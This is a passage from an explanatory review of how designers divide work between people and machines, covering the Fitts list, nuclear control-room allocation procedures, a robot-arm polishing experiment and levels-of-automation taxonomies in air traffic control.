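| Plausibility | Designers automate mainly to improve performance, so a theory can leave out many other variables |
| Explanatory adequacy | The statements are consistent with each other and draw on what psychologists knew about overload, fatigue, boredom and memory |
| Interpretability | Readers can understand it without equations or interconnected functions |
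| Simplicity | No rival allocation model is as simple |
| Descriptive adequacy | In real systems, machines mostly collect data and run automatic controls, while people diagnose, plan and decide |
| Generalisability | It covers physical and mental functions, and people in highly automated systems still keep track of the bigger picture |

De Winter and Dodou's case for simplicity is stronger than it may look. Critics had complained about everything the Fitts list omits, but a model that includes every variable can fit any case after the fact without predicting much. De Winter and Dodou contrast the list with a 2008 system that decided how long to wait between messages to a car driver, using intricate calculations to estimate the driver's workload from age, speed and the curve of the road. The result was precise, but it applied to one narrow problem, and they doubted that it would hold outside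 the laboratory. The Fitts list is vaguer, but people can apply it to a cockpit, a factory or a kitchen.

The claim about real systems has weaker support. De Winter and Dodou rely on general statements by other researchers, such as the observation that designers automate routine, repetitive tasks. They do not count allocations in a sample of systems and check how many the list predicts correctly. Such a count would need an independent measure of who performs each function better. Without one, a researcher could treat a machine's doing a task as evidence that machines do it better, and no allocation could contradict the theory.

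De Winter and Dodou also count cost as part of performance, along with precision, power and speed. This makes economic sense, but none of the eleven statements in the Fitts list mentions cost, and including it makes the theory harder to refute. If a company automates a job that people do better, a defender can say that the machine was cheaper. De Winter and Dodou criticise theories of complementarity for being relatively immune to scientific scrutiny, but their version of the Fitts list has some of the same immunity.

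De Winter and Dodou concede that some of the eleven statements in the Fitts list may no longer hold, and de Winter's later work with Hancock supports this. But if the list can survive as a theory after individual statements become false, the theory must be more general, namely that designers automate what machines do better. That may well be roughly true, but a designer who knows only this rule still has to find out what machines do better.

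De Winter and Dodou go beyond prediction at one point, where they say the most important regularity of automation is that if the machine surpasses the human, the function "must be automated". This plausibly describes what engineers tend to do, but it is wrong as advice in the control centre with 60 checks and 6 plans. There, the designer should give the plans to the person even though the machine is better at planning.

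The difference between description and advice matters because many people use the list as advice. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review in which practitioners' opinions indicated that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions. Defending the list as a theory partly answers Fuld's remark that function allocation is a useful theory but not a practical method. It does not show that those practitioners were using the list well. The list's popularity does not show that it is true either, because a rule can persist simply because it is easy to remember.

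Part of their argument defends the 1951 report more than the list. They show that the report raised the problems of monitoring, lost skills and taking over from failed machines long before these became standard topics, and recommend that researchers cite it more positively. The report deserves that credit, but none of those warnings appears among the list's eleven statements.

### Sharing a polishing tool with a robot

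Few researchers have tested the list by building one system and dividing its functions in different ways. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, did this with a robot arm and 26 participants (22 of them men) aged 22 to 42. The task imitated polishing a damaged surface, such as an aircraft fan blade, where a worker must put the tool in the right place and press with the right force.

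The participants used a tool with handlebars, mounted on the end of the arm. A flat screen beneath it showed three dark rectangles of "damage". Pressing on a rectangle with a force of more than 5 newtons, about the weight of half a kilogram, gradually removed the damage, and pressing harder removed it faster, up to a limit of 40 newtons. Pressing where there was no damage, or where it had already been removed, created new damage, which the researchers called overblending. They asked the participants to finish as quickly as possible while keeping overblending to a minimum.

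Each participant did five trials with each of the four ways of dividing the two functions, in an order that varied between participants. When the robot did everything, the participant supervised. The researchers programmed the robot to stray outside the damaged area at certain points, and the participant had to press a button to stop it.

| Who moves the tool | Who applies the force | Main results |
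|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Rated about as highly as supervising the robot |
| Person | Robot | Rated most useful and satisfying |
| Robot | Person | Most frustrating and least satisfying |
| Robot | Robot, with a person supervising | Fastest, with the least physical demand; second in the ratings |

Mol and colleagues expected people to do better and feel better when they moved the tool and the robot did the pressing than when the roles were reversed. They based this on their reading of the Fitts list, that people are adaptable and machines can apply steady force. The ratings clearly supported this expectation, as participants found this division more useful and satisfying than either the reverse or doing the whole job by hand.

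The evidence on performance was more modest. The two mixed arrangements took about the same time. Overblending was lower when the person moved the tool, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4 times in 100). Neither mixed arrangement was faster or more accurate than a person working without help. Mol and colleagues point out that such a robot could still be worth having because it reduces physical strain.

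The researchers conclude that their findings support Fitts's principles. This seems right for the choice between the two mixed arrangements, but less clear for the experiment as a whole. They had tuned the fully robotic arrangement to work near the limit of human physical ability, and it was the fastest. A designer who gave each function to the better performer would therefore have given both to the robot, but the participants preferred to keep one themselves.

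Their reasons may have had little to do with whether the person or the robot was better at each function. Participants reported a much greater loss of autonomy when the robot took over the tool's position than when it took over the force. Mol and colleagues suggest that people see deciding where to work as being in charge of the task, and supplying force along a path the robot chose as only reacting. They advise caution because the questionnaire they used was new and has not been fully validated. If they are right, two functions that look equally suitable for automation on a list of abilities can differ greatly in how much autonomy a person loses by giving them up.

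The experiment also shows a problem with measuring functions separately. Participants applied the force themselves both when they worked alone and when the robot moved the tool, but they were significantly more frustrated in the second case. Applying force is apparently a different task when a robot is moving the tool, and a test of how well people apply force on their own would not have revealed this.

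Supervising the robot came second in the ratings, although participants felt less useful and less engaged in that role than in any other. They may have welcomed the rest, and the planted errors gave them something to do. The test was short, and Mol and colleagues warn that people might come to like supervising less over long periods of industrial work.

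## Can allocation be made a design procedure?

By the late 1970s, US Department of Defense regulations required designers to allocate functions as a step in developing a new system. In 1979 and 1980 BioTechnology, a company in Virginia, searched the research literature and the histories of recent military purchases to see how designers had done this. Price and Pulliam report in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems* that their company found no case in which anyone had allocated functions systematically across a whole system.

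Some teams may have allocated functions carefully without leaving a record. BioTechnology also had a commercial interest in the finding, since it recommended developing a method and was then hired to develop one. But a NASA workshop in 1982 independently reached much the same conclusion about dividing work between pilots and automated systems.

Since the 1951 Fitts report, researchers had given designers longer lists, procedural guides and computer simulations of operators at work. According to Price and Pulliam, most of these methods either were never developed into a usable form or depended on large collections of human performance data that did not exist. They were also better suited to visible actions than to thinking. An observer can time a typist, but much of a reactor operator's work can't be seen. The operator may spend ten minutes comparing instruments and predicting what the plant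 will do before briefly touching one control.

Earlier industries had managed without such a method. Car controls took about thirty years to settle into a satisfactory arrangement, while several hundred manufacturers put thousands of models on the road. The designers drove cars themselves and could take a new design from concept to road test in 6 to 18 months. A nuclear power station takes years to build and has thousands of instruments and controls, and the several teams of specialists who design it will never operate it. They can't rely on trial and error to correct a bad allocation.

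### A procedure for the control room

*A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions to Human or Automatic Control* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) sets out a 26-step procedure for reactor control rooms, which BioTechnology developed with Oak Ridge National Laboratory and funding from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Most of the steps belong to the ordinary design of a plant. Pulliam and colleagues called allocation an intractable problem. They thought that designers could not identify all the relevant variables, let alone measure them, and that most decisions involved value judgments, such as safety against cost. They wrote that "there is no cookie cutter", meaning that no formula could replace expert judgment.

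Their procedure therefore treats each allocation as a guess that designers must test. Engineers first propose a general way to perform a function. A panel of engineers and human factors specialists, preferably including an experienced operator, then asks a series of questions.

| Question | Reasons to answer yes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Must a machine do it? | Heat or radiation would endanger people; the task is too fast for them; law or safety policy requires it | Automate, if the machine is feasible |
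| Must a person do it? | Law or a labour agreement requires it; it involves basic policy or turning the plant on or off; automation is infeasible | Give it to the operator, if a person can do it |
| Would a machine clearly do it better? | The machine would control the process more reliably | Automate; the operator may still monitor and intervene |
| Would a person clearly do it better? | The person would control the process more reliably | Give it to the operator, with automated support where useful |
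| Should the steps be split? | Some steps suit a machine and others a person | Divide the steps |
| Would it be useful work for the operator? | The operator is already there, and the work would keep him informed or improve the job | Give it to the operator |

Feasibility includes cost, reliability and development time, as well as whether the technology exists. If a machine must perform a function but can't feasibly do it, the panel divides the function differently or sends it back for another engineering solution. It does the same if a person must perform a function but can't. If the questions don't settle the allocation, the panel can consider other things, such as what workers prefer.

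The panel decides whether a person or a machine would do better by estimating the performance of each separately. Both are good at sorting objects slowly by size, and both are bad at weighing many competing values. Pulliam and colleagues drew a chart with human performance on one axis and machine performance on the other. One corner is for functions that neither can perform acceptably, which the designer should reconsider. The chart therefore deals with ties and with cases where both do badly, which critics said the Fitts list could not handle. But it has no numbers, because Pulliam and colleagues thought that each estimate combined too many factors to measure, so the panel has to judge how large an advantage counts as clear.

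The final question in the table departs furthest from the Fitts list. It can lead a designer to give an operator a task that a machine would do just as well, because a person with too little to do loses track of the plant. Pulliam and colleagues believed that operators keep a mental model of the plant's condition and update it whenever they decide on an action. Automation removes these chances to update the model, so they wanted designers to give the operator the right information and also make him use it.

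The panel may have to make several hundred decisions in each round of design, and it should usually need only a few minutes for each. If the members cannot agree, the chair decides and records the reasons and any important dissent. Pulliam and colleagues thought it better to make a rough decision and test it repeatedly than to try to perfect it at the first attempt.

The tests are deliberately stricter than the initial questions. The panel checks whether operators can do what the allocation requires and will know enough about the automated parts, whether the cost is acceptable, and whether the remaining tasks make a coherent and satisfying job. Designers can experiment with a prototype if they have one, but early in a project they have to reason from what they know about people and similar plants. Any allocation that fails is revised and tested again.

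At this point the panel considers the functions together, which the Fitts list does not require. In the runway example, the panel would have to ask whether a controller who no longer detects conflicts or predicts paths still knows enough to choose a remedy.

### Ventilating a reactor building

Pulliam and colleagues illustrated the outcome of the procedure with the ventilation of a reactor's auxiliary building. The system has to keep the building habitable, cool the equipment and control radiation leaks, both in normal operation and during fires, leaks and equipment failures. They gave only the finished allocation, so the last column below lists a likely reason for each choice.

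| Part of the function | Allocation | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep temperature and airflow normal | Thermostats run the fans, cooling and heating; a program moves the dampers, the plates that direct air through the ducts | A machine does it more reliably |
| Notice that something is wrong | Equipment displays readings and forecasts and sounds alarms; the operator recognises the abnormality | The steps suit different performers |
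| Adjust the thermostats for the season | Operator, by telephoning a colleague in the plant | It is occasional work for someone already there |
| Keep a log | Operator | It makes him look at the readings |
| Start emergency fans; rearrange the dampers for a fire or radiation leak | Operator | A person can interpret an unusual situation |

The system must also filter radiation from the exhaust air, a task that the panel would immediately assign to a machine under the first question. If the panel asked that question about "ventilate the building" as a whole, the answer would be "partly", so the panel would have to break up the function before allocating anything.

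Suppose the panel tests this allocation against a fire. The operator has to rearrange the dampers, but a program has been moving them all day, and he may not know their positions. He is probably also dealing with alarms from other equipment. Pulliam and colleagues described a similar danger elsewhere in the plant. An automatic device keeps the coolant at a set level, so when a small leak starts, it draws on the reserves. The operator sees nothing wrong until an alarm sounds, then tries to send in more coolant from reserves that are already empty.

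For the ventilation system, the panel might respond by adding a display of damper positions, or by automating the damper settings for a fire and having the operator confirm them. Either change creates a new allocation to test. A display costs little but gives the operator one more thing to read during an emergency. Automating the response saves him time but works only if the program identifies the fire correctly.

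Pulliam and colleagues set a general rule that the operator should be able to override automatic control, but made an exception for some safety systems that he cannot fully control. They argued that such a system really allocates the function to the people who designed or required it. This is true in that people chose the response in advance, but the designer will not be in the control room to see whether the emergency resembles the one he planned for.

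The paper that proposed the procedure had no comparison of plants designed with and without it, so it could not show that the procedure was worth the extra work. It reported that human error caused about half of the accidents that led to a release of radiation, while less than 10 per cent of design effort went into considering the human role. These figures show that the problem was important, but not that the procedure would solve it. The abstract promised steps leading to an "optimal allocation", but a paragraph later it denied offering an ultimate solution. The second statement is easier to defend without a comparison.

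### Fuld's objection

"The Fiction of Function Allocation" (1993), by Robert Fuld, was the most direct attack. It appeared in the first issue of the magazine *Ergonomics in Design*. According to Hancock and Scallen's *The Future of Function Allocation* (1996), Fuld argued from his own experience that formal allocation was a problematic and frustrating way to do practical design. Major textbooks nevertheless continued to recommend formal allocation. Fuld returned to the subject in 2000.

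The 1983 nuclear study contains some evidence for his side. Systems theorists had advised designers to "keep the solutions out" and define functions abstractly until the functional design was complete. Pulliam and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because engineers imagine a future plant by adapting earlier ones. In their procedure, the panel therefore allocates a function only after the engineers have chosen a tentative way of performing it. By then, the engineers may have made much of the decision. For example, a proposal to control ventilation with thermostats implies that no operator will switch the fans on and off all day, and the panel may do little more than supply reasons for that choice.

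A defender of formal allocation can reply that the panel is allowed to reject the proposal. This power is real early in a project, when a change means redrawing a diagram, but much weaker once the equipment is on order. Whether formal allocation is a fiction therefore depends partly on when it happens. Fuld's objection is strongest against a team that fills in the allocation forms after designing the plant, and weaker against one that uses them to compare designs it could still build.

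Hancock and Scallen were less surprised by Fuld's criticism than by the lack of any response to it in three years. They wrote that if silence meant agreement, the field apparently accepted that function allocation had failed. They thought the mistake was trying to fix the division permanently during design, because designers never know enough about the situations in which people will use a system. They proposed dynamic allocation, in which functions can move between person and machine during operation.

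This explains why a careful panel could still get the ventilation wrong. It might test the allocation against a fire and against a radiation leak, but not against both at once with half the instruments out of order. The designer could address this without moving functions during operation, by giving the operator better ways to override the equipment or by revising the allocation after some years of experience. If functions do move, the designer still has to choose the rule for moving them in advance. In an exchange that included Hancock and Scallen's *Triggering Dynamic Function Allocation* (1997), a reader agreed that dynamic allocation was far superior in complex systems but asked who would trigger the change. If the machine triggers it, for instance when it detects a critical event, the designer has allocated one more function to the machine.

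### Can it be rational?

Researchers debated function allocation as a whole at two meetings in the autumn of 1997. The first international conference on allocation of functions met in Galway, Ireland, at the start of October. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the field's main professional body in the United States, held a debate at its annual meeting. *Can the Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever Be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) summarises that debate. The five participants included Harold Van Cott, who had helped write the literature review behind the nuclear procedure, and Peter Hancock, who had just declared static allocation inadequate.

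Whether allocation can be made a design procedure depends on what we expect of a rational procedure. There is a good case that it can if we require only that designers consider the relevant facts, give reasons, test their decisions and change them when they fail. Medicine and law work this way without formulas. The nuclear procedure meets this standard, and a team that follows it will at least notice that it is making an allocation.

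The best case against a design procedure starts with the number of possible allocations. If each function can go to either a person or a machine, a system with five functions has 2⁵, or 32, possible allocations. One with 300 functions has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, not counting those that share a function or change who does it in an emergency. Designers cannot compare them all. They also can't decide each function separately, because the value of giving the operator one task depends on what else he is doing. Cummings borrows the term "curse of dimensionality" from a later article by Thomas Sheridan, another of the debaters, to explain why allocation will never have an exact mathematical solution.

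Both arguments seem correct. A procedure can be rational without finding the best answer, but then two competent panels may follow it and reach different allocations. A reviewer can tell whether the panels considered the right questions, but not whether they found the best allocation.

*The NATO Defence Research Group Workshop on Function Allocation* (Beevis and Essens, 1997), presented at Galway, described a NATO group's review, between 1988 and 1991, of the techniques that human factors engineers used in different countries. The group judged the techniques for function allocation the weakest class. Most of them only ranked people against machines. A ranking might show that a computer predicts flight paths better than a controller, but not how many more aircraft could land as a result, so designers could rarely connect the analysis to system performance.

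NATO researchers then held a workshop on improving function allocation. They agreed that designers needed it, but nobody presented a new technique, and they concluded that the approach had not changed significantly in three decades. Their most practical recommendation was to test allocations as early as possible, through simulations and quick prototypes. This supports the second half of the 1983 procedure more than the first, because the panel's initial guess matters less if a team can put an operator in front of a mock-up within weeks.

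Older, Waterson and Clegg published a critical assessment of task allocation methods in 1997 and a method of their own in 2002. De Winter and Dodou's evidence that practitioners still favoured the Fitts list is plausible, because a list takes minutes to use, while the nuclear procedure needs a panel, a formal record and several rounds of testing. *Function allocation in complex systems* (2013) proposes moving the subject away from decisions about single tasks and involving the people who commission, sponsor and use a system.

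### Allocation by type of thinking

In 2014 the engineer Cummings proposed a simpler aid, based on what kind of thinking a task requires and how much uncertainty surrounds it. The first three of her four categories of thinking come from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, and she added the fourth.

| Type of behaviour | Example from flying | Cummings's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Skill: practised, nearly automatic action | Holding a heading, altitude and speed | Automate, if sensors are reliable |
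| Rule: choosing and following a procedure | Responding to an engine warning light | Consider automating, if the rules are established and tested |
| Knowledge: forming a plan from an understanding of the situation | Deciding where to land without engines | Use computers to organise and filter information |
| Expertise: quick judgment based on experience of varied conditions | Handling a failure after many different failures | Leave the reasoning to a person, with a computer's help |

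Uncertainty usually increases from the top of the table to the bottom, but it can also make a simple task unsuitable for automation. Driving consists mostly of practised movements, yet in 2014 a driverless car had great difficulty following a traffic officer's gestures because computer vision was unreliable. An autopilot's task is much easier because instruments measure the aircraft's position and motion precisely. But those instruments can also fail, as they did in 2009, when ice caused false airspeed readings on Air France flight 447 and the pilots could not cope with the resulting uncertainty.

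The 1951 report distinguished between setting rules and applying them. Cummings's scheme improves on this by making the condition of the sensors part of the decision. It also shows why a function may not have one correct allocation. A controller can usually follow rules to choose which of two aircraft lands first, but may have to invent a plan if one crew reports smoke and the other is short of fuel.

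A weakness of the scheme is that it classifies tasks by how people do them. A pilot lands an aircraft using a skill acquired over years, while an automatic landing system solves equations. The advice works well there because both methods happen to suit the same kind of feedback. But a program might use a method unlike human planning to perform a task that is knowledge-based for people, and the category would then be a poor guide to whether a machine can do it. Cummings gives no scale for measuring uncertainty and does not test her scheme against any other. She presents it as a set of questions for engineers and describes allocation as "as much art as science".

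### What the nuclear regulator asks for

The 1983 procedure has lasted a long time in official guidance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews a plant's human factors work using NUREG-0711, whose third revision dates from 2012. The applicant should identify the functions needed to meet the plant's goals and then assign them to personnel, to automation or to both. The Commission expects a structured process that the applicant can repeat as the design changes, with a documented technical basis for each decision. It does not prescribe a particular division, so a reviewer can reject an allocation for which the applicant has no good reasons, but has no standard allocation to compare it with. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, also published a guide for designers who must identify, make and record many such decisions.

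Applying this guidance to an existing plant is difficult. Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues (2022), in *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology*, worked with the electricity company Constellation on a first-of-a-kind digital upgrade of a plant's safety controls. They complained that the existing guidance assumed a "blank slate" design, contained little on producing power as opposed to safety, and did not explicitly cover teamwork. They also found few real examples in the United States. Nearly forty years after BioTechnology had offered its procedure to the industry, the situation was uncomfortably close to what the company had found in the military.

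Their own method is shorter than the 1983 one. A team identifies the functions, chooses scenarios, allocates the functions and documents the results. The allocation workshop's methods included expert observation, standard questionnaires about workload and situation awareness, and a discussion after each scenario. An upgrade has an advantage over a new plant because its operators already know how the old allocation works.

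New reactor designs have since raised a different problem, because some may be able to remain safe without any action by an operator, and in some cases without a computer acting either. In many existing reactors, the nuclear reaction slows when the core gets hotter. Others can use gravity or the natural circulation of water to remove heat without pumps. *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) repeats the official definition of function allocation, which mentions only personnel and automation. A draft rule the Commission introduced in October 2024 would require applicants to show how they meet each safety function, including by such physical means.

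Commission staff explain the change in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (2025), a review published in a 2026 volume of *Energies*. They describe a burst tube in a steam generator, where water heated by the reactor turns other water into steam. The reactor should shut down automatically, with the operator as a backup. The operator then follows procedures to isolate the damaged generator, although automation could take over some of those steps. Meanwhile, natural circulation carries cooling water over the fuel without anyone having to control it, but the operator still needs to know that it is working.

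The old question of whether a person or a machine should cool the core therefore leaves out a possible answer, natural circulation. People still affect the function, because a worker who leaves a valve closed after maintenance can obstruct the circulation long before anyone needs it. The Commission's staff want allocation methods to follow such errors through the design, maintenance and operation of a plant. They have not settled all the categories themselves, since they class natural circulation as a "passive safety feature" in one place and an "inherent safety characteristic" in another.

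They also wanted to know whether researchers had produced better methods since 1983. They found 8,729 sources after removing duplicates, and narrowed these to 123. More than 39 per cent described allocations only in qualitative terms, and nearly 25 per cent used quantitative methods, such as adjusting a robot's share of an assembly job when the human worker slows down. Most of the rest mixed the two. Quantitative methods appeared about five years later than qualitative ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the field has not simply progressed from lists to measurement.

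The reviewers concluded that no type of method was good or bad in itself, and that the choice of method should depend on the setting, the technology, the risks and how complete the design is. None of the traditional methods adequately covered people, intelligent software, active safety equipment and passive features together. *Function Allocation: Myths, Process, and Emerging Methods* (2025), an Idaho National Laboratory paper on the first findings of a systematic review, starts from two questions also posed in 1983: whether full automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, designers still have to divide the work between people and machines.

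A review of publications can more easily show what researchers have proposed than what designers do. The Commission's staff say they found few technical reports from companies and agencies, possibly because these are hard to obtain. Records of real allocations would most likely appear in such reports. The staff also left out research on driving because they considered it too different from running a reactor.

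The Commission's staff suggest comparing allocations in simplified control room simulators before anyone builds the plant. These simulators use only tasks based on skills and rules, so people who are not operators can take part and researchers can collect far more data. This would supply some of the measurements that designers lacked in 1983. Designers would learn less about the unfamiliar emergencies in which Cummings would rely on expertise, because the simulators leave those out.

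## Can a function be shared by degrees?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance lets a designer assign a function to personnel, to automation or to both. In air traffic control, "both" could mean that a computer lists remedies for a controller to choose from, or that it sends its own remedy to the pilots unless the controller objects in time. The controller's job would be very different in each case. Since the late 1970s, engineers and psychologists have tried to grade the arrangements between fully manual and fully automatic work.

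### Supervising a robot under the sea

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed remotely controlled undersea vehicles, which carry cameras and mechanical arms. Thomas Sheridan was an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Divers were reaching the limits of depth and skill at which they could work safely. A machine with a fixed program could do undersea tasks that never varied, but many tasks were different every time, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could handle those alone. An operator on the surface could steer every movement of the mechanical arm, but the pictures were murky, the signals were delayed, and the arm was much clumsier than his own.

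*Supervisory control* was a compromise. A person sets goals for a machine, watches it and steps in when needed, while a computer controls the machine for short periods and under limited conditions. T. L. Brooks was building such a system, called SUPERMAN, at MIT. The operator taught a robot arm a task by moving it into position and pressing buttons that recorded each step. To take a nut off a bolt, the arm would grip the nut, turn it 180 degrees and pull. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go and repeated the cycle. Otherwise the nut was free and the program ended.

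A designer could not have assigned "remove the nut" to either the person or the machine alone. The operator chose the nut, demonstrated the movements and set the force, while the computer determined how many turns to make. The division could also change at any moment, because the operator could take over by pulling on his control stick. If the stick and the robot arm were in different positions by then, the system had to resolve the mismatch before he could continue.

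The MIT engineers distinguished *sharing* control, in which the person and the computer work on the same task at the same time, from *trading* it, in which one hands the task to the other. Researchers still argue over which is better, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents the question as a debate.

Supervision also creates new work. Somebody has to teach the machine, monitor it and decide when to intervene, and none of these functions appears on a list of what the old manual system did. According to the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), automation had created more and more jobs over the previous 15 years with very high responsibility and very little to do. The 1951 Fitts report had expressed concern about giving air traffic controllers this kind of role.

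### Ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank put the possible divisions on a scale of ten levels. Sheridan later explained, in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The table applies their levels to choosing a remedy for two aircraft converging on one runway.

| Level | What the computer does | If the controller does nothing |
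|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help until the controller has decided | No instruction goes out |
| 2 | Lists the options | No instruction goes out |
| 3 | Lists the options and suggests one | No instruction goes out |
| 4 | Selects one action, which the controller may or may not take | No instruction goes out |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the controller approves | No instruction goes out |
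| 6 | Selects an action and tells the controller in time to stop it | The computer's instruction goes out |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the controller what it did | The computer's instruction goes out |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the controller only if asked | The computer's instruction goes out |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to tell the controller | The computer's instruction goes out |
| 10 | Decides whether to act and whether to tell the controller | The computer decides |

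The computer needs permission to act at level 5 but not at level 6. Suppose two aircraft are converging, and the computer finds a remedy while the controller is busy talking to a third. At level 5, the remedy stays on the screen until the controller approves it, and the aircraft keep converging. At level 6, the computer sends it to the pilots, even if it is a bad remedy that the controller would have rejected given another ten seconds. Requiring permission is safer when the computer's choices are poor and there is time to spare, and more dangerous when the choices are good and time is short.

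Level 7 is the last level at which the computer automatically reports every instruction it has issued, so the controller can correct the next one. At level 8 it reports only when he asks, so he has to know that there is something to ask about. At level 9 he depends on the computer's program to select what he needs to know.

Other scales divide the levels differently but usually still distinguish systems that need a person's permission to act from those that act unless a person vetoes it. MITRE's *Lessons lost automation in aviation definition of automation* describes a five-level scale that Endsley and Kiris published in 1995. At the "consensual" level the system acts once the person agrees, while at the "monitored" level the person can only veto.

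### Four stages

The ten levels mostly describe choosing an action and carrying it out. They barely cover who finds the aircraft or works out where they are heading, although a controller depends on that work to choose between remedies. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a system's work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level, so describing a system takes four values, one for each stage.

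They also proposed two rounds of criteria for choosing the profile. In the first round, the designer asks what a proposed level would do to the person:

- Would the mental workload be reasonable?
- Would the operator still understand the situation?
- Would he become complacent and stop checking the machine?
- Would he lose skills that he might need later?

If the answers are bad, the designer changes the level and asks again. The second round covers practical matters such as the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

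Suppose a designer wants the computer to choose remedies and send them without approval. In the first round, the designer sees that this would reduce the controller's workload in heavy traffic, but the controller might lose track of the traffic and get out of practice. So the designer lowers the level of automation and has the computer suggest a remedy instead. In the second round, the designer considers that a wrong remedy could cause a collision, which is another reason to require the controller's approval. After the same two rounds, a designer might let a computer assign parking stands to aircraft without approval, because a mistake there would cause a delay of only a few minutes.

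This was a real change from the Fitts list, because a designer using the 2000 model starts by asking how automating a function would affect the person. The claim in the 2000 paper's abstract to offer "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far seems too strong. The criteria identify the effects a designer should look for, but they don't establish how much loss of skill is acceptable for a given reduction in workload. Two competent teams could therefore apply the same criteria and choose differently, as they could with the nuclear procedure of 1983.

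### Two runway systems with the same total

Dividing the work into stages shows why a single overall score for how automated a system is can mislead. The two systems below are hypothetical. A stage scores 1 if the computer helps the controller, 2 if it does the work once the controller approves, and 3 if it does the work without needing approval.

| Stage | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Computer combines radar data, flight plans and fuel reports (3) | Radar shows positions; controller asks the pilots for the rest (1) |
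| Analyse it | Computer predicts the paths and flags a conflict (3) | Computer draws a line ahead of each aircraft; controller judges whether they conflict (1) |
| Choose an action | Computer lists standard remedies; controller chooses (1) | Controller marks the two aircraft; computer chooses a remedy (3) |
| Carry it out | Computer drafts a message; controller reads it to the pilots (1) | Computer sends the instruction to the cockpits (3) |
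| Total | 8 | 8 |

In System A, the controller has little to do until the computer flags a conflict, and then he has to decide what to do and speak to the pilots. In System B, he scans the traffic all day and talks to pilots about their fuel, but once he has marked a conflict he can only watch. He also has to check whether the pilots comply, which the computer would do in System A, because checking again involves gathering and analysing information.

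The two systems also fail differently. If faulty radar data cause System A's computer to miss a conflict, the controller may miss it too, because he has stopped working out the paths for himself. In System B, the computer might tell an aircraft that is short of fuel to go round for another approach. The controller may know about the fuel because he has just asked the pilot, but the computer has already sent the instruction. System B therefore breaks the 1951 report's principle that the best-informed person should decide.

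If both computers fail, System A's controller is out of practice at finding conflicts, while System B's controller is out of practice at resolving them. Experimenters have since tested how well people cope in both kinds of job, but a designer can see from the profiles alone that the two controllers would need different training.

### Endsley and Kaber's alternative

Mica Endsley and David Kaber published a different taxonomy in 1999. They divided a task into four roles. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* lists these as monitoring, generating options, making the decision and carrying it out. Each of their ten levels assigns every role to the person, the computer or both. Three choices for each of four roles would allow 81 combinations, so the ten levels include only some of them.

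Endsley and Kaber separated generating options from choosing one, so they could describe a restriction that Sheridan and Verplank's scale does not isolate. At their "decision support" level, the computer proposes remedies and the controller can choose one or think of his own. At their "rigid system" level, he can choose only from the computer's list. The controller decides in both cases, but the rigid system would prevent him from improvising, an ability that the 1951 list counted among people's advantages.

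### Ranks, not measurements

The numbers on these scales rank the levels, like finishing places in a race, but the steps between them are not equal. Moving from level 1 to level 2 gives the controller a list that he can ignore, while moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when he does nothing. A designer cannot add or average such numbers, so the matching totals of 8 for the two runway systems don't measure a shared quantity.

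Even the order of the levels depends on mixing several questions. The 1978 scale mostly concerns who thinks of the options at its lower levels, who authorises the action at its middle levels, and who finds out about it at its upper levels. A designer might want a computer that acts without permission but shows the controller every option it rejected, and no single level describes that. Automation and the person's control can also increase together, although a one-line scale suggests that more of one must mean less of the other. For example, a computer that predicts the paths and lets the controller try out remedies on the screen before using one gives him more control.

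Another complaint is that the levels describe designs but don't help designers choose between them. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, call the taxonomies largely descriptive for this reason. Sheridan replies that the 1978 report was never intended to guide design. That is a fair defence of the original scale, but not of the 2000 model, which he co-wrote and which was supposed to help designers choose.

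Real systems also move between levels. An aircraft's autopilot, its automatic throttle and the display that shows the pilot how to steer are separate devices, and the pilot can switch them on in different combinations. Several airlines tried to write their policies around a strict hierarchy of levels. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration reported in 2013 that, after some experience, these airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed. They then let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. Endsley's version partly allows for this because the level for a given task can change over time, but the designer still has to decide what would cause the change.

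In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. Its task force thought the levels drew too much attention to the computer and too little to how it works with its operators. It wanted designers to state explicitly which mental functions and responsibilities they were giving to whom, and to expect the allocation to vary with the phase of the mission and the rank of command. In effect, this was a return to allocating functions one at a time, with more attention to when each allocation applies.

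### The 2018 exchange

Kaber opened a debate on levels of automation in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he acknowledged criticisms that designers should not use some of the levels, that the levels do not show who is responsible for the outcome, and that they address the wrong design question. He still wanted to improve the levels rather than abandon them. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) summarised his view that researchers needed to describe how people respond to each level and then use those descriptions to build more detailed frameworks.

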